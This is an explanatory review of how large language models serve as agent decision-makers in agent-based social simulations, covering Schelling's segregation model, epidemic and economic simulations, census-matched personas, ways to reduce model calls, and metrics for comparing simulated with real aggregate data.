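# Large language models as decision-makers in agent-based social simulations, and how well they reproduce real aggregate human patterns

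## What is an agent-based model, and what changes when a language model makes the decisions?

An agent-based model is a computer simulation of many agents, which may stand for people, households or firms. Each agent follows a procedure for deciding what to do, and its actions change the situation of other agents. Over many rounds, the researcher records aggregate patterns, which are results for the whole population, such as how segregated a city becomes, how an epidemic rises and falls, or where a price settles. Agents usually aren't trying to produce these patterns. Social scientists use agent-based models to test theories and explore policies, particularly, as Vanhée, Borit and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling*, where experiments on real people would be difficult or unethical.

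Since 2023, researchers have been replacing the hand-written procedure inside each agent with a call to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. That procedure is easiest to see in an agent-based model small enough to run with coins on a table.

### Schelling's checkerboard

The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know how much segregation could arise from individual choices, with no law or landlord enforcing it. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) scattered 138 pieces of two kinds at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns. A piece's neighbours are the pieces on the eight squares that touch its own. A piece stays where it is if at least some minimum share of its neighbours are of its own kind. Otherwise, it moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition. The pieces take turns until none needs to move, and the rule for moving doesn't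 take into account what other pieces will do later.

An agent with n neighbours, s of them of its own kind, stays put when s/n is at least the threshold τ. Suppose τ is 3/8 and an agent has eight neighbours, three of them like itself. Then s/n equals τ, so the agent stays although the other kind outnumbers its own by five to three. If one of the three like neighbours leaves and its square stays empty, the agent has two like neighbours out of seven, or 0.29, which is below 0.375, so it moves. Suppose its new square has six neighbours, three of them like itself. The two like neighbours it left behind now each have one fewer neighbour of their own kind, and the three unlike neighbours at its new square each have one more unlike neighbour. Any of those five may now fall below the threshold and move in turn.

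On Schelling's first board, a piece was content if at least half its neighbours were of its own kind. In the random starting layout, 43 of the 138 pieces were discontent, and the average share of like neighbours was 53% for one kind and 46% for the other. Once all the pieces had settled, those averages had risen to about five-sixths and four-fifths, and the number of pieces with no neighbour of the other kind had risen from 13 to 54. The rule did not require this much separation, since an evenly mixed pattern, such as alternating diagonal lines, would also have left every piece content. When Schelling moved the same pieces in a different order, the separation was even stronger, and two-thirds of them ended up with no unlike neighbour.

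When pieces demanded that about one-third of their neighbours be like them, they ended up with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for each unlike one. When they demanded one half or more, the ratio was above four to one. Schelling found that segregation climbs fastest between demands of about 35% and 50%, because several effects multiply. A higher demand makes more pieces discontent at the start, each mover then settles among more of its own kind, and each move unsettles more of the pieces that had been content. Schelling did all this by hand on small boards and warned that the numbers had no counterpart in real cities. The lasting lesson is the qualitative one, that people who would accept a mixed neighbourhood can produce a sharply divided town by moving one at a time.

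### Two old difficulties

Schelling chose the threshold himself rather than taking it from a survey of house-hunters, and he also chose the size of the neighbourhood and the rule for moving. This is normal practice. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) describes the usual rule as one the modeller programs from a mixture of assumption, theory and data. The problem is that the collective result can depend on the details of a rule that the modeller more or less made up.

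Models of public opinion show how badly. Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, set out two classics, in both of which an opinion is a single number between −1 and 1. In the older one, by Morris DeGroot, each agent repeatedly adopts the average opinion of its contacts, and under a wide range of conditions the whole population ends in agreement. Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause added one condition, that an agent ignores anyone whose opinion is too far from its own:

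x_i(t+1) = the average of x_j(t) over all contacts j for whom |x_i(t) − x_j(t)| ≤ ε

With ε = 2, no two agents are too far apart to influence each other, and the population converges as before. With ε at about 0.3, it can split into groups that never come to agree. The outcome therefore depends on the value of ε that the modeller chose.

The other difficulty remains even when the output looks right, because many different rules can produce the same pattern. In one variant in Schelling's own paper, each piece wants three of its own kind on the eight surrounding squares and treats an unlike neighbour exactly as it treats an empty square, so it wants company but has no objection to the other group. The board still settled with just over 75% like neighbours, and 38% of the pieces had no unlike neighbour, compared with about 40% when every piece wanted half its neighbours to be its own kind. An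 observer who saw only the finished boards could hardly tell which motive had produced which, and Schelling concluded that aggregate patterns usually do not reveal individual motives.

Zhao and colleagues argue that a simulation that produces a pattern provides a sufficient cause of it, but not a necessary one, so it shows only one way the pattern might arise. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Carl Craver, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales will multiply numbers correctly, but most people don't multiply that way.

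### What takes the place of the rule

In *SOCIOVERSE2*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) write any social simulation as B = f(P, E), where B is behaviour, P is the population, E is the environment, and f is the agent's decision module. On Schelling's board, P is the two kinds of piece, E is the layout, and f is the comparison of s/n with τ. In a generative agent-based model, a language model serves as f for some or all of the agents. A program describes the agent and its situation in words, sends that text to the model, and extracts an action from the reply. Everything else (the board, who meets whom, how an infection passes between them) can remain ordinary code.

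A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To produce a reply, a program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature (T) controls the draw. The program in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose an agent must answer with one word, and the model gives "work" a probability of 0.8 and "home" 0.2. At T = 1 these probabilities are unchanged. At T = 0.5 they become 0.94 and 0.06, and at T = 2 about 0.67 and 0.33. As T approaches zero, the likelier word is chosen every time. In a simulation of 1,000 agents with identical descriptions, about 200 would therefore stay home at T = 1, and none would at a temperature near zero.

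Developers first train a language model to predict text from the web, encyclopaedias and code, which produces a base model. They then train it further on examples of instructions carried out well, often with people's ratings of its answers, until it behaves as an assistant. This produces a post-trained model, such as ChatGPT. The distinction matters here because the model behind a simulated villager or voter has usually been trained to be helpful.

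Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) argue in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* that training text contains traces of how people reason, argue, hesitate and make up their minds, so a model that predicts such text well should have picked up regularities in what people do. They add that the text is heavily Western and English-language. Other attractions, according to Ju and colleagues, are that agents might do things nobody had written into them and that people can easily read instructions in plain language. For some subjects there is also no good rule to write. Williams, Hosseinichimeh and colleagues (2023) observed in *Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents* that epidemiology has no single validated theory of how people change their behaviour when a disease spreads, so many epidemic models leave behaviour out or feed in past data on it.

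All this helps with the first difficulty, that modellers invent the rules. It helps much less with the second, because a language model is one more candidate for f, and reproducing a pattern does not show that it is the right one. A language model is also harder to inspect than Schelling's rule, which anyone can read. Ju and colleagues stress that nobody can tell in advance how a language model will interpret its instructions, and Zhao and colleagues worry that it may draw on information unrelated to what the modeller had in mind.

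Language models can also help write a simulation's code, for instance in NetLogo, a programming language for agent-based models. The agents still follow written rules, so the question of whether a language model chooses as people would does not arise. Of the 22 papers that Vanhée and colleagues reviewed in 2025, 20 used the language model mainly to power the agents and one mainly to generate code.

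### From one village to simulated societies

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), the paper that set off the field, was meant to produce believable characters for games and other interactive software, not to match real data. The researchers considered it untenable to write by hand everything a character might do in an open world. They built Smallville, a village in the style of the game *The Sims*, with 25 characters run by ChatGPT. Each character began as a paragraph of description, and a program kept a written record of its experiences and fed the relevant parts back to the model. The researchers gave one character, Isabella, the wish to throw a Valentine's Day party. Although nobody had written a rule for passing on invitations, 13 characters, including Isabella, knew about the party after two days of game time, and five of the 12 she had invited came.

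To test the characters, Park and colleagues had 100 people rank their answers to interview questions by believability. The full system ranked above versions with parts of the memory removed and above answers that crowdworkers had written in character. This is evidence that people found the characters believable, but there was no real village to compare them with. Simulating two days cost thousands of dollars. Park and colleagues also noticed that the characters were oddly polite and agreeable, which they attributed to instruction tuning, part of the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Isabella rarely refused a suggestion for the party, even when it didn't suit her, and in time she adopted other people's interests as her own.

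A few months later, Williams and colleagues aimed for something closer to a known collective result. Their agents live in a town called Dewberry Hollow during an outbreak of a virus called Catasat. The researchers made up both names so that the language model, a version of GPT-3.5, would not draw on associations with real places or diseases. Each day, the model gets a short text about each agent and answers whether that agent will stay at home. Ordinary code then works out who meets whom and who falls ill. When the text left out the agents' symptoms and the outbreak, the disease infected nearly everyone in a town of 100 in a single wave. When it included each agent's symptoms and the share of the town newly infected, the peak was lower, fewer agents caught the disease, and the epidemic lasted about twice as long. With 1,000 agents, several waves appeared when the virus was less contagious.

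Williams and colleagues judged these patterns qualitatively similar to those of recent pandemics, but they did not fit them to case counts from any real town. The agents' behaviour seems repeatable. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reports the same main patterns from 462 decisions by a DeepSeek model given the original prompt. A dissertation from Williams's university, also titled *Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents* (2026), studies how much the epidemic results depend on the prompt and the choice of language model.

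Simulations of economies and social media followed in October 2023. *EconAgent* (2023) tests whether familiar economic regularities appear in a simulation of a whole economy without specially designed decision rules. The language model receives an agent's income, savings and living costs and returns two numbers between 0 and 1, a propensity to work and a propensity to consume. *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Alternative News Feed Algorithms* (Törnberg et al., 2023) examines how the way a platform chooses what users see affects the quality of conversation, including under designs that no real platform uses and that therefore can't be observed. It draws personas, which are descriptions of the people the model decides for, from the American National Election Study. The resulting agents share and discuss news on three simulated platforms, each with a different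 method of choosing what they see.

Later platforms are larger and emphasize real data more. OASIS scaled to a million agents. AgentSociety (2025) puts more than 10,000 agents in a simulated city where they travel, talk and earn money, and SocioVerse (2025) draws its population from the profiles of 10 million real users. Zhang and colleagues, who developed SocioVerse2, see the purpose of these simulations shifting from showing that lifelike behaviour appears at all, to matching real populations, to having AI agents run the study. SocioVerse2, released in September 2026, is meant to explore what would happen under conditions nobody has yet observed, and researchers can step in and change the simulation. Its trial cases include classic agent-based models, segregation in Chicago, and economic indices published after the language model's training data end.

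Taillandier and colleagues point out that even if a simulation starts with a realistic population, agents with varied backgrounds may behave alike once it is running, so researchers have to test for this directly. Zhao and colleagues, like Larooij and Törnberg in a critical review a year earlier, found that many studies still relied on some form of believability, as they had in 2023. These studies also often treated evidence that individual agents work as intended as evidence about the society they make up.

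## How is a language model connected to the simulation?

The formula B = f(P, E) describes a single moment. A simulation repeats it many times, and what the agents do in one step changes the conditions they face in the next. Zhang and colleagues write this as a pair of formulas:

B(t) = f(P, E(t))

E(t+1) = g(E(t), B(t))

The step number is t, and f is still the decision module. The population P normally stays the same for the whole run. The environment E(t) is everything outside the agents that can affect them at step t, such as a map, prices or the news. The behaviour B(t) is the set of actions that all the agents take in that step. The function g is the part of the program, usually ordinary code, that works out how those actions change the environment.

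### One time step

In Zhang and colleagues' simulation of Chicago, for example, households live in 781 census tracts, the small areas for which the US census publishes figures, and decide at each step whether to stay or move.

A step begins with the events the researcher has scheduled. In the example, two transit stations open in one tract, a news item goes out to the whole city, and a notice goes out to one ward. The program then puts together a separate text for each household. Every household gets the news, but only those in the ward get the notice. The program also adds the persona and a memory, which by default holds the household's last eight actions.

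The resulting prompt can be short. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (Chopra, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) simulates New York City during the COVID-19 pandemic with a template of a few sentences. The template has blanks for the person's sex, age, region and income, the number of new cases nearby, the months since the pandemic began and any stimulus payment, followed by questions about isolating at home and going to work. It rules out replies such as "It is unclear" and requires a yes or no with one sentence of explanation. The case numbers come from the simulation rather than the historical record, so the agents react to the wave they have produced.

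The program must then turn the reply into an action that code can carry out. SocioVerse2 converts every reply into an action of a fixed type, such as move, stay or post, with details such as the destination. It also stores a short reason and a label showing whether the decision came from a language model, a rule, a fallback or a replay of an earlier run. In the example, one household chooses to move, names a tract and gives the reason "safety offsets low own-group share". A written rule returns the same kind of action, so a researcher can switch between the rule and the language model without changing the rest of the program.

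The Chicago program limits how many households can move in a step and how many a tract can take in, so not every household that chooses to move does so. In the example, 93 households chose to move and 37 did. The modellers wrote these limits, so hand-written rules still shape the aggregate pattern. All the moves take effect together at the end of the step, whereas Schelling's pieces moved one at a time. The program then recalculates the racial make-up of each tract, which completes E(t+1), and records every agent's action in a table and in that agent's memory.

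Because the memory contains only recorded actions, the program can rebuild it exactly. A researcher can therefore replay the first four steps of a finished run without calling the language model, add a media campaign at step 5, and compare the result with a branch that has no campaign.

Some agents can also use tools within a step. *Shachi* (Kuroki, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a framework for building such simulations, distinguishes actions, which change the environment and move the clock on, from tool calls, which let an agent look something up or run a calculation before it decides. It also keeps the persona, memory, tools and language model as separate parts, so that a researcher can change one and hold the others fixed.

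A yes or no can enter the equations of an older model quite directly. In the New York simulation, the chance that agent i catches the disease in one step is

p_i = 1 − exp(−(β × S_i / n_i) × the sum of I_j × (1 − A_j) over all contacts j)

S_i is the agent's susceptibility, n_i is its number of contacts, and β measures how easily the disease spreads. I_j is 1 if contact j is infected and 0 otherwise. A_j is the language model's decision for contact j, 1 if the contact stays at home and 0 otherwise. If β is 0.5, S_i is 1, and three of ten contacts are infected, the chance of infection is 14%. If one of those three stays at home, the chance falls to just under 10%.

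Chopra and colleagues value this separation of behaviour from biology. Epidemiologists often summarize an outbreak by the number of people one case infects, but a high number could mean either a more infectious virus or people who meet more often. The separation is incomplete, though, because the researchers later adjust β until the simulated cases fit the real ones, which can hide some of the language model's mistakes.

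### Personas that match a census

A simulation of a real place needs personas in the right proportions. A census gives reliable totals for each characteristic, such as how many people are over 50 and how many own their homes, but often not for the combinations. A survey has complete records of individuals, but usually in the wrong proportions. Iterative proportional fitting combines the two. *The Fragility Of Synthetic Populations Over Time* (2026) describes it as a common method for building simulated populations.

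Suppose a survey of 100 adults contains 30 owners and 20 renters aged 50 or over, and 20 owners and 30 renters under 50. According to the census, 44% of adults in the area are 50 or over and 65% are owners. The procedure first multiplies the older group by 44/50 and the younger group by 56/50, so that the age groups match the census. That leaves 48.8 owners, so it multiplies all owners by 65/48.8 and all renters by 35/51.2. Ownership now matches the census but age no longer does, so the procedure adjusts for age again, then ownership, and so on.

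| | Older owners | Older renters | Younger owners | Younger renters | All older | All owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Ages adjusted | 26.4 | 17.6 | 22.4 | 33.6 | 44 | 48.8 |
| Ownership adjusted | 35.2 | 12.0 | 29.8 | 23.0 | 47.2 | 65 |
| Ages adjusted again | 32.8 | 11.2 | 31.6 | 24.4 | 44 | 64.4 |
| Ownership adjusted again | 33.1 | 11.0 | 31.9 | 24.0 | 44.1 | 65 |
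| Final values | 33 | 11 | 32 | 24 | 44 | 65 |

Starting from the survey keeps the link between age and ownership. Someone with only the census totals might assume that the two are unrelated and estimate 28.6 older owners (44% of 65) instead of 33.

The 30 older owners in the survey now stand for 33 people, so each has a weight of 1.1, while each of the 20 older renters has a weight of 0.55. To turn weights into agents, *A Simulation of Ageing and Care Accessibility in Italian Inner Areas* (2025) draws survey records at random in proportion to their weights, and the same record can be drawn more than once. *GTA* (2026), a traffic simulation built on German survey data, scales the weights up to the size of the simulated population and copies each record that many times. For a population of 1,000, each older renter's record would have a weight of 5.5, so it would be copied five times, with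 a 50% chance of a sixth copy.

The procedure only multiplies, so a combination that is missing from the survey stays missing, however common it is in reality. This matters more as attributes are added. The eight attributes in *The Fragility Of Synthetic Populations Over Time*, which include age, household size and number of cars, have more than 17 million possible combinations, and no survey covers more than a small fraction of them. When a researcher needs a group that is missing from the data, SocioVerse2 either adds invented respondents, labeled as invented, or leaves the group out and reports the gap.

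The match also depends on how accurate the labels are. *SocioVerse* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the forerunner of SocioVerse2, used iterative proportional fitting on 12 attributes to simulate a US presidential election. Its pool consists of social-media users, who mostly don't state their income or education, so classifiers estimate these. A simulated population could therefore fit the census perfectly even if some of the estimates are wrong.

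The remaining step is to turn each row of data into text. In *GTA*, a language model writes a description of the person that matches the attributes and adds "personality cues". No census records these cues, so the language model supplies part of P as well as acting as f. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) instead extracts personas from real people's social-media posts, then selects and reweights them until the set resembles the target population. It reports a closer match than widely used persona sets on seven tasks.

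### What one language-model agent costs

Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, measured how a single language-model agent affects a well-understood simulation. They took the version of Schelling's model that comes with Mesa, a popular Python library for agent-based models, and changed one agent on a 20-by-20 board. The other agents compare group labels, as Schelling's pieces did. The language-model agent has a persona that loves either blue or red, and it gets a sentence from each neighbour, either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful". For each neighbour, the language model must call one of two functions, one that adds to a count of similar neighbours and one that adds to a count of different neighbours. The original code then uses the counts to decide whether the agent moves.

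Before running the simulation, the researchers tested this small task on four sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The 0.8B model got stuck on the message "I like blue. I do not like red" when its persona loved red, and it chose the wrong function every time for "The sky is beautiful". The 2B model handled the plainest messages, but it repeatedly made the same mistake on a less direct one and got stuck on a list of three neighbours. The 4B and 9B models passed every check.

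Blando and colleagues then ran 60 steps of the simulation, 20 times with the language-model agent and 20 times without it. In both versions the share of contented agents rose from about 65% to nearly 100%, and statistical tests found no difference between them. The original model took about 2 seconds in all, while the version with one language-model agent took 8,917 seconds, or about 7.3 seconds for each of its 1,220 calls.

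The unchanged dynamics are weak evidence that a language model can safely replace the rule. The board holds about 320 agents, so one agent is 0.3% of the total, and the study estimated the share of contented agents only to within about five percentage points. The special agent could have misjudged its neighbours at every step and the result would almost certainly have looked the same. The running time is more informative, because if all 320 agents had used the language model, the same 20 runs would have needed about 390,000 calls. Made one at a time at that speed, those calls would take 33 days.

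### Making fewer calls

Making a separate call for each agent lets every agent have its own persona, history and surroundings, but simulating a city this way takes many calls. In their Chicago simulation, Zhang and colleagues represent 2.65 million residents with 19,235 agents, so each agent stands for about 138 people. A household decides in two phases, first whether it is satisfied where it lives and then where to go. Even at this reduced scale, separate calls for every agent would take 19,235 × 15 × 2 = 577,050 calls over a run of 15 steps.

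To reduce the number of calls, they sort the agents into 241 archetypes by race, income, family type and neighbourhood type. Agents of the same archetype in the same tract share a call, and each then draws its own action from the result. A run now takes about 275,000 calls, which use 350 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens. That is roughly 1,270 tokens of prompt and 73 of reply per call. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens, a run would cost about $430 with grouping and $900 without it.

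Grouping agents only halves the number of calls because households in different tracts have different schools, transport and neighbours, so they need different prompts. Fewer agents can share a prompt when it describes more of their situation, and here only about two share each call on average. If the archetype alone determined the answer, 241 × 15 × 2 = 7,230 calls would be enough.

Chopra and colleagues, who proposed the archetype method, accept much coarser prompts. Their New Yorkers differ only by a few broad categories such as age and income, and all of them get the same information about the disease and stimulus payments. About 400 calls are then enough for one weekly decision by each of 8.4 million agents. For each archetype k, the program puts the same question to the language model M times and estimates a probability:

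p(k) = the number of yes answers for archetype k, divided by M

Each member of the archetype then decides by its own random draw. If p(k) is 0.8 for the question about work, about 8,000 members of an archetype of 10,000 go to work. In *Large Population Models* (2025), a step with K archetypes and A possible actions takes K × A × M calls, however many agents there are. Agents in this later version of the method can also change archetype during a run.

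The weak point is M, the number of calls per archetype, which was 3 in the main New York experiments. Suppose the language model would say yes 80% of the time in the long run. All three answers will be yes about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), and then every member of the archetype goes to work. If each of the 10,000 members had its own call, the number at work would typically vary by about 40 from one run to the next. With three shared calls, it varies by about 2,300, because all members have the same error. A larger M shrinks these errors, and errors in different archetypes partly cancel out. Chopra and colleagues compared one, three and six repetitions, and more repetitions clearly improved the results of GPT-3.5, the older and weaker of the two language models they tried.

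Sharing also means that two members of an archetype can differ only by chance. Giving each agent its own history would make every prompt unique and break up the groups. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss real differences between people and that it has so far handled only simple actions. But it took 95% less running time than one call per agent. It also gave the best forecasts when they allowed each design 300 calls per step, though under that limit the design with one call per agent could simulate only 300 people.

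A hybrid model reduces the number of calls by using the language model only for the most important agents. In a social-media simulation that Zhang and colleagues rebuilt from earlier work, a language model drives 300 influential and active users, while 700 ordinary users follow a classical opinion rule such as Hegselmann and Krause's. Each of the 300 has a double among the rule-driven users. At every step, the program scores the stance of the influential user's latest message and gives that score to the double. The ordinary users then respond to it as they would to any other opinion. At one call per user per step, 14 steps take 4,200 calls, compared with 14,000 if the language model drove all 1,000 users. Adding ordinary users adds almost no computation until there are millions of them.

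The drawback is that the 300 influence the ordinary users but the ordinary users never influence them, so this simulation can't show opinion leaders following their audience. The modeller also has to go back to choosing a rule for most of the population, and the rule that fitted best varied from one political movement to another.

A mixture of agents can match aggregate human data more closely without reproducing how individuals behave. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared language-model agents with people who repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours in a network. Adding some agents that chose at random brought the group closer to the human data in certain respects, such as how synchronized its fluctuations were, but the mixture still did not reproduce how people respond to their neighbours' cooperation.

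A researcher can also replace the large language model with a much smaller one trained to pick from a list of options. In *S²-MAS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one on 2.93 million examples from surveys, mostly about household finances, and used a separate ledger to work out how each choice affected cash and debt. The model made 24 million choices in just under four hours on 14 graphics processors. Such a model can't explain its choices or choose anything that isn't on the list, and training it takes a large set of recorded human answers to similar questions, which many topics lack.

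Decision models, a new class of general-purpose AI model, are also fast, and they need no such stock of answers. They return a probability for every option in a single pass, so the simulation does not have to ask M times. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, estimate that 500,000 decisions, enough for 10,000 agents over 50 periods, would cost $3 to $9 with Perplexity's decision model, $25 to $70 with cheaper language models and $400 to $600 with more expensive ones. However, decision models cannot reason at length, and their developers tuned them for jobs such as sorting customer requests rather than for imitating people. Saxena and colleagues leave training them on human choices to future work.

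## How is the match between a simulation and real aggregate data measured?

If a simulated economy ends the year with 5.2% unemployment and the official figure is 5.0%, the error is the difference, 0.2 percentage points. A simulation may also produce a distribution of survey answers, a map, a series of monthly figures or a general tendency, and each of these needs its own measure.

| Target | Example | Usual measure |
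|---|---|---|
| Level | Unemployment this year | Absolute error |
| Time series | A monthly confidence index | Mean absolute error, correlation |
| Distribution | Answers on a five-point scale | Total variation distance, Wasserstein distance |
| Spatial index | How segregated a city is | Difference in the dissimilarity index |
| Stylized fact | Unemployment falls when output grows | Whether the sign or shape is right |

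### Levels and time series

For a single level, the error is the gap between the simulated value s and the real value y. For a series of T periods, the mean absolute error is the average gap:

MAE = (1/T) × the sum of |s_t − y_t| over all periods t

A similar measure, the root mean square error, squares the differences between simulated and real values before averaging them and then takes the square root, so one large difference raises the error more than several small ones with the same total.

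Correlation measures something else, namely whether the two series rise and fall together. With s̄ and ȳ for the averages, it is

r = sum of (s_t − s̄)(y_t − ȳ) / √(sum of (s_t − s̄)² × sum of (y_t − ȳ)²)

Correlation or mean absolute error alone can make a bad simulation look good. Suppose a real monthly index runs 50, 52, 51, 54. A simulation that gives 40, 42, 41, 44 has a correlation of 1 with the index but is off by 10 points every month. A simulation that gives 52 every month has a mean absolute error of only 1.25, although it never changes and its correlation is undefined.

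*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes two large comparisons of experiments on people with language-model versions of the same experiments. Simulated and real effect sizes had correlations of roughly 0.5 and 0.85, but the language models overestimated the effects in both comparisons. Such simulations may be good enough for picking the most promising of ten policies, but not for estimating how large a policy's effect would be.

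### Distributions

An average can match perfectly while the population behind it is wrong. Here are real and simulated answers to a question on a five-point scale, in percent:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Simulated | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Real, this answer or lower | 10 | 30 | 70 | 90 | 100 |
| Simulated, this answer or lower | 0 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 100 |

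Both means are 3. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 1.2 for the real answers (0.2 × 4 + 0.4 × 1) and 0.2 for the simulated ones.

Total variation distance adds up the gaps between the shares p_k and q_k for each answer k and halves the sum:

TV = ½ × the sum of |p_k − q_k|

The gaps are 10, 10, 40, 10 and 10 points, so the distance is 0.4. This means 40% of the simulated people would have to change their answer to match the real distribution.

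Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, takes account of how far they would have to move. On a scale with equal steps, it is the sum of the gaps between the cumulative shares, the last two rows of the table:

W = the sum of |P_k − Q_k|

These gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so W is 0.6 scale points per person. Unlike total variation distance, Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart the answers are. If the 40% of real people who answered 3 had all answered 4 instead, both distances from the original answers would be 0.4. If they had all answered 5, total variation distance would still be 0.4, but Wasserstein distance would be 0.8. So total variation suits answers with no natural order, such as which party someone votes for, and Wasserstein suits scales.

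Some studies instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p_k × log(p_k / q_k). It can't be computed in this example because no simulated person answered 1 or 5, so the formula divides by zero. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as survey respondents, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which avoids this problem by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. In this example, it is 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

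The missing extremes can matter a great deal once agents interact. If only people who answer 5 join a protest, 10% of the real population joins but no simulated agents do. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a review by Adornetto and others found that simulated behaviour varied less than human behaviour in most studies that checked. Some newer tests therefore compare whole distributions. *SimBench* (2025), for example, contains 7,167 cases from 20 datasets, each pairing a question with the full distribution of human answers.

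### Maps and general patterns

The standard index of segregation between two groups is the dissimilarity index. If tract i holds b_i of the B members of one group and w_i of the W members of the other, then

D = ½ × the sum of |b_i/B − w_i/W| over all tracts i

The dissimilarity index, D, is the total variation distance between two groups' distributions across census tracts. If 70%, 20% and 10% of one group live in tracts A, B and C, and 10%, 20% and 70% of the other group do, D is 0.6, and 60% of either group would have to move to match the other's distribution. In the 2010 census, D between Chicago's Black and White residents was 0.835.

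The formula doesn't depend on which tract is which. Swapping the entire populations of A and C leaves D at 0.6, even though both neighbourhoods are now wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compare the racial make-up of each tract in their simulated Chicago with the census.

Matching a stylized fact is a looser test still. To test whether unemployment falls when output grows, a researcher checks that the two are negatively correlated in the simulation. This is attractive because it needs no data on a particular country or year, but very different processes can pass. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of language-model simulations, reran an earlier simulation in which agents make friends one by one. In the original version, each newcomer saw how many friends everyone else had, while in the new version, agents talked to each other without seeing those numbers. Both versions produced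 the pattern familiar from real networks, in which a few agents have very many friends. The measure of how fast the distribution's tail thins out was 1.90 in one and 2.13 in the other, a difference well within the margin of error.

A test of this kind also needs cases in which people showed no significant effect, because checking only known effects would miss those that appear only in the simulation. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published experiments, in which language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

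### How good could the score be?

Even a perfect simulation would not score perfectly, because the real data come from a sample. In the five-point example, two random samples of 100 people from the real population would typically be about 0.11 apart in total variation, and two samples of 1,000 about 0.03. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) measures this sampling variation by splitting its surveys in half and comparing the halves. One of its statistics divides the gap between the parties' supporters by the same gap in the human test sample. For a second sample of real people, this ratio ranged from 0.98 to 1.09, so the statistic cannot distinguish a simulation in that range from real people.

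For correlations, the same idea gives a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that an error-free prediction could be expected to reach. The researcher splits the respondents at random into two halves, computes the results for each half and correlates them. If this correlation is r, the reliability of the full sample is approximately 2r/(1 + r), and the ceiling is the square root of the reliability. With r = 0.8, the reliability is 0.89 and the ceiling is 0.94. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports an average ceiling of 0.90 for its survey of many societies. Since 0.90² is 0.81, about a fifth of the variance between societies in that survey is sampling noise, which no model should be expected to predict.

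*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) shows why the ceiling is worth computing separately for each result. Two halves of its human sample ranked the questions by average answer almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. A language model with no extra training reached 0.71, a shortfall that noise in the human data does not explain. For differences by ideology, the two human halves agreed with each other at only 0.35, while a language model that the researchers had trained further on survey data from 2024 reached 0.47 against half the sample. The model could exceed 0.35 because its predictions contain no sampling noise, whereas the second half of the sample does. The ceiling for a prediction compared with half the sample is √0.35, or 0.59, which is above the model's score.

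Individual data are noisy too, because people change their answers. Hullman and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Park and others, who interviewed 1,000 people, built an agent from each interview and asked both the agents and the people the questions in a large US survey. The people answered again two weeks later. The agents' accuracy, divided by how well people reproduced their own answers, was 85%. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for instance, this score would mean that the agents matched 68% of people's answers.

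A simulation model can also set a ceiling. Zhang and colleagues replaced the rules in ten classic agent-based models with each of three language models. They scored each run by how close its results came to the average of ten runs of the original rule-based model, with 1 for perfect agreement. The rule-based model scored 0.911, since chance makes its runs differ, and the three language models scored between 0.885 and 0.900. On two of the ten tasks, some language models happened to score higher than the rules. Overall, the language models matched the average rule-based results almost as closely as the rule-based model's own runs did. This comparison doesn't show whether the language models resemble people, because it uses no human data.

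### A baseline and unseen data

A simulation's score can be compared with a ceiling, the best possible score, and a baseline, the score a trivial method would get. For a monthly index, the obvious baseline is to repeat last month's figure. Zhang and colleagues simulated 300 manufacturing firms to estimate the US purchasing managers' index, a monthly survey measure in which any value above 50 means that manufacturing is expanding. Over 32 months, the simulation's mean absolute error was 0.892 points, which is small for an index that stays near 50 but almost the same as the 0.894 from repeating last month's figure.

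The baseline matters even more when a simulation receives last month's figure as an input. Zhang and colleagues' simulation of consumer confidence mixes the previous official value into each month's result. Comparing it with a method that lacks this figure would make the simulated households look more accurate than they are, because some of the accuracy comes from the official statistics.

Fitting raises a similar difficulty, because nearly every simulation has settings that its makers adjust until the output looks right, and a good match on the data they used for this is to be expected. Zhang and colleagues' simulation of the German car market comes within 0.44 percentage points of the real market shares, on average, across 13 groups of brands and 41 months. But they used the real registrations to correct the simulated shares after the run, and they call the result a calibrated reconstruction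 and make no claim about forecasting. The average also hides how hard it is to match small brands. For the Chinese carmaker BYD, the typical error was 0.16 points, nearly a third of its average share of 0.51%.

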